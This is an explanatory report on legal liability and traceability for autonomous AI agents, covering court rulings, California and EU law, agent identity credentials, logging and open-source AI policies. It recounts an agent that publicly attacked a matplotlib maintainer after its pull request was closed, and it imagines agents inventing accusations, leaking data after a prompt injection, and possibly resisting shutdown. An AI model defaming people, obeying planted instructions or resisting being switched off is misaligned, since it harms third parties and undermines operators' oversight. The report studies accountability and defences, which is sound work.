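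The decision is often cited as proof that companies are responsible for what their AI does, but it carries little legal weight. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in a message to a mailing list for lawyers (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to decide what precautions a careful company should take. He inferred a lack of care mainly from the misleading answer and the airline's failure to explain it.

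The facts are also quite different from those of a dispute over a pull request. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service, and the misleading statement appeared on its own website. A maintainer is not the operator's customer and usually has no reason to rely on anything the agent writes. The case is still relevant because it rejected the idea that software can take the blame in place of the party that uses it.

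### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has made part of this idea law. Assembly Bill 316 applies to civil cases against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under the resulting California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the governor's signature on 13 October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

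The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create a new right to sue, and the claimant still has to prove every element of an existing claim, such as negligence. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. The California Legislature amended the ban on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences remained.

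An operator may not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent decided to write the post, but may argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to write it. These arguments would be hard for courts to separate because much of the evidence would be the same, including how independently the agent worked and how unusual its behaviour was. The ban on the first argument therefore helps claimants most when the harm was easy to foresee and the defendant has little to offer except the agent's independence, and less when the agent's behaviour was truly surprising.

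### The European Union's new product liability rules

In the European Union, by contrast, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if a defendant refuses, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains.

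According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Each member state has to put the directive into national law, and some are late. The delay matters to victims because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties until national law does. Germany published its Act on 27 October 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers who are not defendants. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)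 reports that Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

The directive will be of little use for most harms that agents cause on other people's platforms. It covers death, personal injury (including medically certified psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not damage to reputation or purely financial losses. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally, even if they also use it privately. Under the directive, a manufacturer might have to pay if its defective agent deleted someone's family photographs from a shared drive, but not if the agent corrupted a maintainer's work files.

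The directive also covers some parties better than others. A company that sells access to an AI model is a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who runs an agent at home normally isn't supplying a product to anyone. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This could exclude the developers of a free agent framework, though a business that built the framework into a commercial product could be liable for its defects.

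Each country's own law still governs carelessness and defamation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill some of the gaps but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission in the United Kingdom opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the law has not yet changed.

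### Can anyone discipline an agent?

All these rules apply to people and companies. Kolt explains why it would be hard to control the agent itself. Economists and lawyers have three main ways of controlling human agents, and he argues that each may fail when the agent is software.

Incentives work on people because people want money and fear losing it. A program has no such motives unless someone builds them in, and a program built to protect its own resources would have a conflict of interest with its user. Incentives are also meant to correct a lack of motivation, as in a dishonest manager, but an AI agent often fails because it lacks the competence to do the job properly.

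Monitoring is difficult because agents work quickly, in large numbers, and sometimes in ways people do not expect. Reviewing every step would also cancel the benefit of delegating the work. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but they can make the same kinds of mistake. Monitoring also does not correct the problems it detects.

Enforcement is the last resort. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a court can fine one, and a bad reputation can end a career. Fines and disgrace do not deter an AI agent. Users can switch it off, but this may be costly for a business that depends on it, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist.

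Kolt makes a good case against copying the rules for human agents, but the argument about monitoring is weaker for the cases in this field. The matplotlib operator would have needed a long time to read 59 hours of activity, but very little time to approve each post that named a living person. An operator who cannot watch everything can still review the few actions most likely to hurt someone before the agent takes them.

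The argument about incentives and penalties also applies only to the software. Operators and companies have money and reputations to lose, so Kolt ends by recommending liability for the people involved. Cheong and colleagues are less confident that this would make agents safer. They imagine a literary agency whose AI agents defame rival authors while promoting a client's book. Even if the agency fears lawsuits and spends heavily on monitoring, it may not know how to correct the model reliably. A less scrupulous company might delete its logs or split its system among several firms to avoid liability. Liability could still compensate the defamed authors, but it would not have prevented the harm.

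### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what they can foresee and control, but neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can fully predict what it will do. There may therefore be no one who can fairly be blamed for some of its actions.

The matplotlib case looks at first like an example. By the operator's account, the model providers had supplied general-purpose models, the framework's developers had published general-purpose software, and the operator had asked for bug fixes, so none of them had decided to attack Shambaugh.

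The usual reply is that responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having driven while exhausted. The operator chose to give the agent a blog, let it publish there without approval, and told it to deal with comments by itself. The operator could also have switched it off at any time. This reply is convincing for the days after the agent reported the angry reaction, even if everything in the operator's statement is true. For the first eight hours, before the post appeared, whether the reply is convincing depends on what the operator should have expected from that set-up.

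The reply is less convincing when the operator has been careful. Suppose an operator gives an agent narrow permissions and requires approval for anything public, but hidden instructions on a stranger's web page cause the agent to leak a third person's data. The operator chose to use an agent and could have switched it off, but had no reason to do so. A rule that held operators responsible merely for using an agent would no longer be based on fault. There may be good reasons for such a rule, since the operator benefits from the agent's work and the victim does not, but it needs a separate justification.

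A narrower gap in responsibility remains even when the operator was careless. A human who had researched and written the attack would have deserved blame for malice. If the agent did it unprompted, the operator deserves blame only for poor supervision, and nobody deserves blame for malice. The victim can still be compensated, because a court can order a careless person to pay for all of the damage. Shambaugh had a different practical problem, which was that he did not know whom to name in a claim.

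### Dividing the duties

Kolt notes that an agent has many makers, who can each blame the others. He proposes dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to repair it. It also helps to ask who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it once it began. The table applies these tests to an agent that runs on its operator's own computer, as OpenClaw agents usually do.

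| Party | Foresee | Prevent | Stop | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows the instructions and can read the results | Chooses permissions and which actions need approval | Can switch the agent off | Often has little money |
| Model provider | Sees patterns across many users, but perhaps only part of one agent's work | Can train the model to refuse or to ask first | Can cut off its own model | Usually has the most money |
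| Framework developer | Knows the software's defaults and reported faults | Can make approval the default before publishing | Usually cannot reach a running copy | May be a volunteer or a large company |
| Platform | Sees the account's behaviour on its own service | Can limit permissions and the rate of posting | Can suspend the account there | Often can, but law and contract limit its liability |

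The operator ranks first on three of the four tests. Only the operator can see the agent's instructions, accounts and actions together, and only the operator can stop it everywhere. This is a strong reason to make the operator primarily responsible. But an operator who is a private person may not be able to pay compensation for a lost career or a ruined project. If victims could sue only operators, many would win judgments that they could not collect.

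Model providers can pay damages, and they influence far more agents than any operator does. If a model readily invents accusations about people who turn it down, one change in training could prevent thousands of such posts. But a provider often cannot tell whether a request for a critical article comes from a journalist or from an agent that will publish it without human review. Making providers pay for every misuse could also lead them to restrict much legitimate work. Holding them responsible makes most sense for faults in the model that they knew about or could have found by testing.

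The matplotlib operator made even this harder by switching between providers. A company that received only some of the agent's requests might have seen an ordinary bug fix, or a request to write about open source, without the surrounding dispute. A victim would also have to find out which company's model had written the post, and the best evidence would be the operator's records.

Switching between models weakens some duties more than others. It undermines rules that rely on a provider noticing a pattern over days, but whichever model wrote the attack still had to process a request to write about a named person. A provider can train a model not to make up facts when it gets such a request, without knowing what the agent did the day before. Dividing the work this way also strengthens the case for holding the operator primarily responsible, because someone who sets up an agent so that no one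 else can see everything it does has a greater duty to check what it does.

Framework developers know less about individual agents, but they set the defaults that many operators never change. It would be unfair to hold a volunteer responsible for everything strangers do with free software. A developer who ships a setting that lets agents publish without approval, and leaves it unchanged after repeated reports of harm, has a weaker defense. A platform's duty is clearest after someone complains, because it then knows about the account and can act against it. Before that, it would have to inspect everything its users post to find the account.

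### An unread post, party by party

Suppose the developer with the calendar problem lives in California and lets her agent keep a public blog about its work. A maintainer, also in California, closes her agent's pull request. That night the agent publishes a post falsely stating that he takes money from a rival company to reject contributions. The developer did not ask for the post and has not read it. The maintainer loses a consulting contract and writes to her the next day, but she doesn't open his message for a week.

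She faces the greatest legal risk. The accusation is a statement of fact, it names him, and other people have read it. If he is a private figure, he would argue that she was negligent to let a program publish claims about people without review. AB 316 prevents her from replying that the agent acted autonomously.

Her strongest defence is that she took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the post. This would be credible if she had told the agent to write only about code and had tested it for some time without trouble, but much less so if she had told it to stand up to maintainers and not bother her with questions. If a court treated the maintainer as a public figure, her better defence would be that she did not know the accusation was false. The week of delay would still count against her, particularly if she had published an address for complaints and then ignored it.

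The model provider faces a lower but real risk of liability. The maintainer could argue that the model had a known tendency to invent accusations and that the provider released it without adequate safeguards. The provider cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously either, because AB 316 covers those who develop AI as well as those who use it. Its strongest defence is that it did not cause the harm, because it did not choose the subject, run the blog or decide that no one would review the posts. It could also argue that the operator was mainly at fault. The maintainer would need evidence about the model's training and testing, most of which the provider holds.

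A claim against the framework's developers would be weaker still, unless their software caused the post in some specific way. They would say that they published a general tool, had no contact with this agent and did not write its instructions. But if a fault in the framework had bypassed an approval step that she had switched on, the claim against them would be much stronger and the claim against her much weaker.

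The platform that hosts the blog has the strongest legal protection. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A model provider has a less certain claim to this protection because its own model generated the words. In the European Union, a hosting service can lose its protection if it knows that content is illegal and does not act quickly.

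If this had happened in Europe, the new product liability directive would probably not help the maintainer against any of the four. It does not cover his losses, which are a damaged reputation and a cancelled contract. He would have to bring a defamation claim under national law, and the developer who never read the post would still be the most obvious defendant.

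## How can an agent's action be traced to a person?

GitHub's terms make a human responsible for every account, but a free account needs only an email address. Someone who wants an explanation or compensation from that person must first find them.

Tracing an action means working out whether an agent performed it, which agent it was, and who is accountable for that agent. Knowing one doesn't establish the others. The matplotlib agent's website identified it as an agent, and its account name distinguished it from other agents, but neither identified its operator. Conversely, a well-known developer may post under a real name without disclosing that an agent wrote all of the text.

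An agent can disclose that it is an AI and still mislead people about whom it acts for. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes one such deception, in which the agent claims to represent a user who does not exist.

### How many agents disclose themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven had published both a stable user-agent string (the name a program sends to a website with each request) and the internet addresses their requests come from, which a website needs to verify that name. Six made their traffic look like that of a person using an ordinary browser.

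The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not tests of how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. It also leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so these figures don't measure what share of agents on GitHub disclose themselves.

### Labels on automated accounts

The simplest way to disclose an agent is to label its account. X (formerly Twitter) requires automated accounts to carry a label and stay connected to an account run by a human. According to X's *About automated account labels*, owners who turn on the label also connect their own account, so other users can see who manages the bot. X's developer guidelines also require the bot's profile to state who operates it. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require X's written approval before anyone runs a bot that writes replies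 with AI.

The label gives people somewhere to send complaints, and X can suspend the connected account as well as the bot. But the label doesn't prove who runs the connected account, which may be as pseudonymous as the bot.

An operator who wants to hide can also leave the label off. Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it* reported that when Twitter introduced the label, owners had to opt in and the company did not plan to audit them. X now requires the label, but its help page still describes it as appearing once an account joins a "test group", so it is unclear how consistently X applies the rule. X also prohibits automation outside its official programming interface and can permanently suspend accounts that break this rule. An agent that types into a logged-in browser breaks it, but X has to detect the agent before it can act. Open-source projects that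 ask contributors to label AI-written commits also rely on contributors to be honest.

### Signed web requests

Websites usually recognise bots by their user-agent strings and internet addresses. But anyone can copy a user-agent string, and an address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted their draft in September 2026, but it is not yet a standard.

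The method uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The agent's provider keeps one key private and publishes the other at a web address. Whenever the agent contacts a website, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request and includes the web address. The website downloads the public key from that address and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone with the private key must have signed those parts of the request. The website can then recognise the same address on later visits and decide whether to allow, slow down or block requests that use it.

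This helps establish which agent service sent a request, but Meunier and Major note that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". If a large company publishes the key on its own website, a complainant at least knows which company to contact. But a hobbyist could publish a key at a new address and abandon it after causing trouble. The protocol does not try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

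Signed requests also have technical weaknesses. Someone who intercepts one may be able to resend it until the signature expires. If the signature covers only the website's name, they could also change the rest of the request. If someone steals a private key, the owner can remove the matching public key, but websites may keep accepting requests signed with the stolen key until they next refresh their copy of the public key.

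Web Bot Auth is not meant to identify individual users. The draft leaves delegation to other standards and recommends keys that represent a role or a company, since a key tied to a named person would make that person easy to track. It also warns websites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, because most requests from both people and programs have none. A signature on a request to GitHub reaches only GitHub's servers, so it would help a maintainer only if GitHub displayed the result of checking it.

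### Identifiers for individual agents

Thousands of agents working for different customers may share one company's web address. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested giving each agent a unique identifier that would connect its actions to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea by proposing an identifier for each instance of an agent, meaning the model together with the tools, memory and history it has for a particular user. If two people ran OpenClaw with the same model, their agents would have different identifiers.

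The identifier becomes useful when it leads to other information. Someone can check the identity of a person or company and link it to the agent, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding. The link doesn't have to be public. A certificate can add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval.

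An identifier could also work across several platforms. It could show that the same agent runs accounts on GitHub and Wikipedia, which the agent's GitHub credentials can't show. It could also connect an agent to any helper agents it starts. If the matplotlib agent had returned to PySCF from a different account, as it once suggested, the same identifier on both accounts would have let the maintainers recognise it immediately.

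Attackers can steal identifiers or use them to pick out valuable targets. Certificates are unreliable if the issuer doesn't properly check what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes adding information about an agent's software and behaviour to its identity, and cryptographically binding that identity to identifiers its user already has. This could help show whether an operator had swapped one agent for another. It would be harder to apply to an agent like the one in the matplotlib case, which had permission to rewrite its own personality file.

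### Authenticated delegation

An agent's identifier doesn't show what its user allowed it to do. Many agents impersonate their users, for instance by operating a browser, and websites can't distinguish the two. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends giving the agent a credential that names both the user who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out, so that a service can identify both from the start. GitHub does a limited version of this by recording when an app acts in a user's name.

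South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain how such a credential could work. They extend two standards that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another, and OpenID Connect lets a user log in to a website through an identity provider such as Google. Their procedure has four steps:

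1. The user logs in to the identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives its own token, which can include its abilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and can include an address where services check whether the user has withdrawn it.
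4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks the signatures and permissions before it lets the agent act.

The user's signature is meant to prevent an agent or a stranger from forging the permission, but the credential identifies the user only as well as the identity provider does. South and colleagues would allow the credential to be linked to an ordinary email account or to a stronger form of digital identity. If the provider knows only an email address, a complainant gets as little information as GitHub's sign-up page provides.

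The permissions also vary in how reliably a service can enforce them. It can block access to a particular repository, but it can't reliably enforce an instruction to be courteous. South and colleagues therefore recommend formal limits on the files, tools and services an agent can use. A model could translate the user's plain-language wishes into such limits for the user to check, though users may miss mistakes. An attacker who takes control of the agent can still misuse whatever permissions it has.

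Later systems try to make the permissions more precise. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of an operation. Another, Bounded Agents, tracks what an agent has already done and spent so that it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. On GitHub, SUDP could show whether an operator approved a particular pull request or gave an agent general permission to open them.

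Companies are developing similar systems for online shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed authorisations tied to the contents of a transaction, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents. Shops have a direct financial reason to check that a customer authorised a purchase, but volunteers who maintain free software have no comparable payment system to do the checking for them.

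### Logs as evidence

Only a log can show what an agent did, because a delegation credential records just what the agent was allowed to do. The relevant logs are usually split among the platform, which can record which account acted and when; the operator's framework, which can record instructions and drafts; and the model provider, which can record requests to its model. Shambaugh had access only to the platform's public record.

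The most useful log entry would often be the operator's approval. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight layers", systems that let a person review and stop an agent's actions, and suggest that these systems could record each explicit approval. In the matplotlib case, such a record could have shown whether the operator saw the attack before the agent published it.

Operators can delete or rewrite logs on their own computers. One defence is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored after it. But an operator could recalculate all the later fingerprints unless someone else had kept a copy of a recent one. An operator could also never record an embarrassing event. South and colleagues suggest including a logging address in the delegation token, where platforms could record what the agent did on their services.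 This would create a second record of the agent's actions, but it would not include the private instructions behind them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to connect agents' logs, identities and permissions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations could make these logs tamper-proof and trace each action back to a human's authorisation. Their proposed project covers agents inside businesses, where the owner controls both the agents and many of the systems they use. At first it will exclude external agents from untrusted sources, and a maintainer would have to treat most agents from outside their own project as untrusted.

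The institute received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announced a 10 November talk about the feedback while the project was still being planned. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covers the full lifecycle of a delegation and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity.

### A pull request with a delegation credential

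Suppose GitHub accepted the credentials that South and colleagues propose. To use one, the developer with the calendar problem logs in to an identity provider that has checked her passport, and she registers her agent there. She then signs a token that allows the agent to open one pull request on the calendar project and answer comments on it until Friday. The agent presents the token when it submits the fix. GitHub checks that the signatures are valid, that she has not withdrawn the permission, and that the token covers this project.

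On the pull request, the maintainer sees a notice that an AI agent submitted it for a verified person. The notice includes the agent's identifier, its permissions, their expiry date and a link for complaints. The developer's name, her passport details and her instructions to the agent stay private. GitHub has a record of the account the agent used and a pseudonym for the developer, supplied by the identity provider. Only the identity provider holds her verified name.

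The notice doesn't show that she read the fix. For that, the credential would have to include her approval of the finished change. The notice also doesn't show that the code is any good, so the maintainer still has to review it.

Suppose the agent responds to criticism by making up an accusation against the maintainer. He can report it to GitHub, which can remove the comment and suspend the account. GitHub can also pass the complaint to the identity provider, which can forward it to the developer without telling the maintainer her name. She can withdraw the agent's permission. If she does not respond, the provider could suspend the credential.

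If the maintainer wants to sue the developer, he needs her name. Apart from the developer herself, only the identity provider can reliably supply it. GitHub can disclose what it has, but that may be only the email address and the pseudonym. The maintainer would have to ask the provider under its disclosure rules or get a court to order disclosure. To identify her, the provider would also need a record linking the pseudonym on the pull request to her verified identity at the time.

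The credential would be less helpful if the agent published the accusation on a blog, as the matplotlib agent did. The token's limits apply only on services that check them, so if the blog's host does not, the agent can publish whatever its account there allows. The credential would link the post to the developer only if the agent used the same identifier on the blog or mentioned the post on GitHub.

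### The conflict with pseudonymity

People contribute under pseudonyms for many reasons, including fear of harassment or of an employer's reaction. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can expose people to doxxing (the publication of their private details) and discourage whistleblowing and unusual ideas. An agent's operator may have the same reasons for staying anonymous as someone who writes their own code.

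*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, so it should be able to browse the web anonymously, as people can. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) disagrees in part, arguing that agents should identify themselves and whoever authorised them, because a website can't otherwise distinguish a user's agent from an unauthorised program copying its content. But it proposes that, by default, an agent could show that a person had authorised it without revealing who.

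The argument for anonymity is stronger for reading than for writing. Reading a public page anonymously places almost no burden on anyone else, while a pull request can take up a maintainer's evening. Human contributors can waste a maintainer's time too, but an agent lets one person do so at many projects at once, under many names.

A maintainer rarely needs to know an operator's legal name. Blocking an agent only requires recognising it when it returns, and asking a question only requires a working address. A legal name becomes necessary mainly when someone wants to bring a claim or when a serious threat requires the police. Operators can therefore keep their pseudonyms in ordinary cases without being permanently untraceable.

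### Identity held in escrow

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity in escrow, revealing it only when needed. They compare the intermediary to an internet service provider, which can share information about a customer in response to a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be able to request a name and on what grounds.

The rules for releasing an operator's name matter because someone could file a false complaint just to learn the identity of a person they dislike. A careful intermediary would forward the complaint first and let the operator answer it. It would release the name only to a court or for a serious reason set out in advance, and would normally tell the operator beforehand so they could object. It could make an exception for emergencies, such as a credible threat of violence.

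Even with escrow, hackers may steal the names, a government may demand them, or the intermediary may apply its own rules badly. Some whistleblowers will reasonably refuse to trust any intermediary with their identity, and a platform that requires escrow will lose their contributions.

Even before anyone complains, the identity provider may be able to see every service where the user's agent logs in with OpenID Connect. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that reveal only selected facts and don't depend on one central provider. These measures protect users but make it harder for platforms to warn one another about a user, because GitHub and Wikipedia, for example, would see two unrelated pseudonyms. An intermediary could connect the pseudonyms after a justified complaint, but this would give it still more power.

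### People who cannot or will not take part

A passport check excludes people who have no passport, and some providers may not accept documents from every country. South and colleagues' framework can instead use an email account or an account from an organisation, so an employer or university could vouch for a contributor. A platform might accept weak proof for a single pull request and ask for stronger proof before allowing an agent to post in large numbers. This would exclude fewer people, but some complainants would be able to trace an agent only to an email address.

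Operators who ignore the scheme are a bigger problem. A platform can't always tell an undeclared agent from a person. If it demands proof of identity only from declared agents, honest operators have to do extra work that others can avoid by passing their agents off as human. On Wikipedia, the undeclared HermeneuticMind faced far fewer questions than TomWikiAssist. If the platform demands proof from everyone instead, human contributors lose their pseudonyms because of other people's agents.

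Rewarding operators who declare their agents may work better than requiring everyone to show identification. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which platforms could make attractive with faster access or higher request limits. A code platform could combine this with low posting limits for all new, unverified accounts. An operator could still run an undeclared agent slowly under a human-sounding name, but flooding hundreds of projects would take longer. Human newcomers could start contributing without showing identification.

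### When an agent names the wrong person

An agent that names its operator, as TomWikiAssist did, may have taken the name from an old file, invented it, or repeated one that an attacker supplied. People could then harass someone who has nothing to do with the agent.

A signed delegation is much better evidence than a name in a comment, provided the agent can't produce the signature itself. An agent that controls a browser where the user is logged in to the identity provider might be able to approve its own permissions. The user should therefore have to confirm the delegation on a separate device or through some other channel the agent can't access.

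A genuine signature shows that the user authorised the agent, but not that they agreed to have their name published. When an agent posts someone's name, the platform can hide it while staff contact the person privately or ask the identity provider whether the name matches the agent's user. Staff can block the agent in the meantime, because they don't need to know who runs it to stop its posts.

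## What do open-source projects allow agents to do?

Most of the well-known AI policies in open-source projects let people use AI to write code, as long as a person checks the result and takes responsibility for it. Projects disagree more about whether an agent may open a pull request itself and how much contributors have to disclose.

### Six policies compared

Manita and Amari scored the AI policies of six organisations. SymPy, matplotlib and LLVM (a collection of tools for building compilers) are individual projects, while the OpenInfra Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation each support many projects. The comparison covers six dimensions:

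- Disclosure: whether and how contributors must declare their use of AI.
- Responsibility: who answers for AI-generated work, and whether the policy deals separately with autonomous agents.
- Human oversight: what a person has to review, understand and be able to explain.
- Licensing: how the policy handles copyright and the terms of AI tools.
- Enforcement: how the project checks compliance, and what happens to people who break the rules.
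- Maintainer workload: whether the policy protects reviewers' time.

On each dimension, a policy scores 0 if it leaves the problem out, 1 if it only mentions it, and 2 if it makes a recommendation. A mandatory rule scores 3 if it treats autonomous agents like people using AI, and 4 if it covers autonomous agents explicitly. A score of 5 also requires some way to verify or enforce the rule.

| Dimension | SymPy | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | Apache | Linux Foundation |
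|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainer workload | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 7 |

The totals measure how many subjects a policy covers and how firmly, not how strictly it treats agents. Matplotlib bans agents from taking part and OpenInfra does not, but both have 18 points because OpenInfra has detailed rules on labels and licensing. Apache and the Linux Foundation score low partly because their guidance is mainly about legal risk, whereas SymPy and matplotlib were more worried about reviewers. A high score doesn't guarantee protection. Matplotlib has the highest score for enforcement, and its policy gave Shambaugh grounds to close the agent's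 pull request, but it could not stop the agent from attacking him on a blog.

The scores are also Manita and Amari's own judgements, and they recommend that independent coders repeat the exercise. Some scores don't fit the scale. Apache and the Linux Foundation each get a 4 for licensing, which should mean that the rule explicitly covers autonomous agents, yet Manita and Amari found that neither policy addresses such agents. Manita also had a stake in the SymPy case, having proposed the policy amendment that the paper discusses.

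The comparison covers policies up to 7 May 2026, and some current policies differ from its description. Manita and Amari report that LLVM's contributors must answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI, a rule they consider stricter than the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. Under LLVM's milder policy of September 2026, contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". Python's main project had no AI policy in February, according to the comparison, but now has *Guidelines for using AI tools*.

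### Bans on agents that act directly

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* lists bots and agents "directly interacting with the project" as an unacceptable use of AI. This includes opening issues, opening pull requests and commenting. LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and gives GitHub's @claude agent as an example. It also bans automated review tools that publish comments nobody has read.

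These two bans differ on whether the developer with the calendar problem can have her agent submit its fix. If she reads the fix and then tells the agent to submit it, she has given the approval LLVM requires. Under matplotlib's wording, she would have to open the pull request herself, because the agent may not interact with the project even with her permission. SciPy's *AI Policy* also requires a human to check the code and submit the pull request.

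A maintainer usually can't tell whether a contributor or her agent submitted a pull request. Still, a stricter rule that requires contributors to submit pull requests themselves gives an honest contributor a chance to notice that the description is wrong or that the project reserves the issue for beginners.

A contributor who opens a pull request on GitHub's web page is more likely to see the project's template. In February 2026 SymPy's developers discussed why so many pull requests arrived without their template, which includes a question about AI. In *PR descriptions being deleted* (2026), Aaron Meurer suspected that almost all of these contributors had bypassed the web page, most of them by having an agent open the pull request. He added that this did not make the agents autonomous, since a person might just have asked a coding tool to submit finished work.

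### A person who can answer questions

Many projects also want a human to respond to reviewers. SciPy requires contributors to understand and explain their code and tells them not to let AI speak for them except to translate or correct grammar. The *AI Policy* of FiPy, a scientific library hosted by NIST, calls for a human to respond to feedback and prohibits unsupervised replies from an agent.

One reason is that a review is partly meant to teach the contributor. A reviewer who started SymPy's discussion of AI-written code explained the problem in *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*. If he describes a pull request's problems in detail, the "author" may type his comments into a model and submit another attempt. The reviewer is then using a model through an intermediary, when it would have been faster to use one himself, and the contributor has learned nothing.

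The other reason to ask questions is to test whether anyone has checked the work. The test is imperfect because a model can write a fluent explanation of its own bad code. It works better in a live conversation, or when the reviewer asks why the contributor wanted the change.

### Disclosure labels

Apache introduced a label for AI-generated code in June 2023. It recommended that contributors add "Generated-by:" and the tool's name to the commit message, the note stored with each change, so that software could later collect these records automatically. OpenInfra then borrowed the idea and made the label compulsory, which Manita and Amari point out is stricter than Apache's policy. It also added a second label, "Assisted-By:", for work in which AI played a smaller part.

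LLVM asks for a label when a contribution contains a substantial amount of tool-generated content. It uses labels to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM are tool-generated. Matplotlib asks contributors in its pull request template whether they used AI and how. SciPy requires more detail, including which text or code is AI-generated, and rejects any pull request without a disclosure. NumPy's *AI Policy* has the same rule.

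These labels depend on contributors to be honest. About a week after SymPy approved its policy, one of its developers described the first results in j-bowhay's *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*. Most new pull requests included some statement about AI, but many contributors understated how much they had used it. One wrote that a human had written all the code and tests, but the developer thought an AI had written that statement, and the tests were clearly AI-generated. When the developer mentioned this, the contributor deleted their GitHub account, although the pull request would have been acceptable with better tests.

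A label naming the tool also reveals little about supervision. "Assisted-by" followed by the name of a model could describe a programmer who asked for help with one function or an operator who wasn't watching when the agent submitted the work. Disclosing who read the change before submission would be more useful for accountability.

### Issues reserved for beginners

Some projects prohibit AI on their easiest tasks even when a person supervises it closely. *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025) added this rule to LLVM's policy in December, two months before an agent took a beginner issue at matplotlib. Baeder argued that these issues help newcomers get to know the code, so using AI to fix them "makes no sense". Matplotlib closes AI-generated pull requests for such issues. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another scientific library, applies the same restriction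 to tasks marked as easy.

Maintainers leave beginner issues open in the hope of gaining a contributor, as Shambaugh did with his. An agent that submits a fix removes that opportunity, even if the code is perfect. Keeping agents off these issues is also one of the easier rules to defend. It barely affects users, because the issues can wait; matplotlib describes its own as not needing urgent resolution.

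### Refusals, bans and reports

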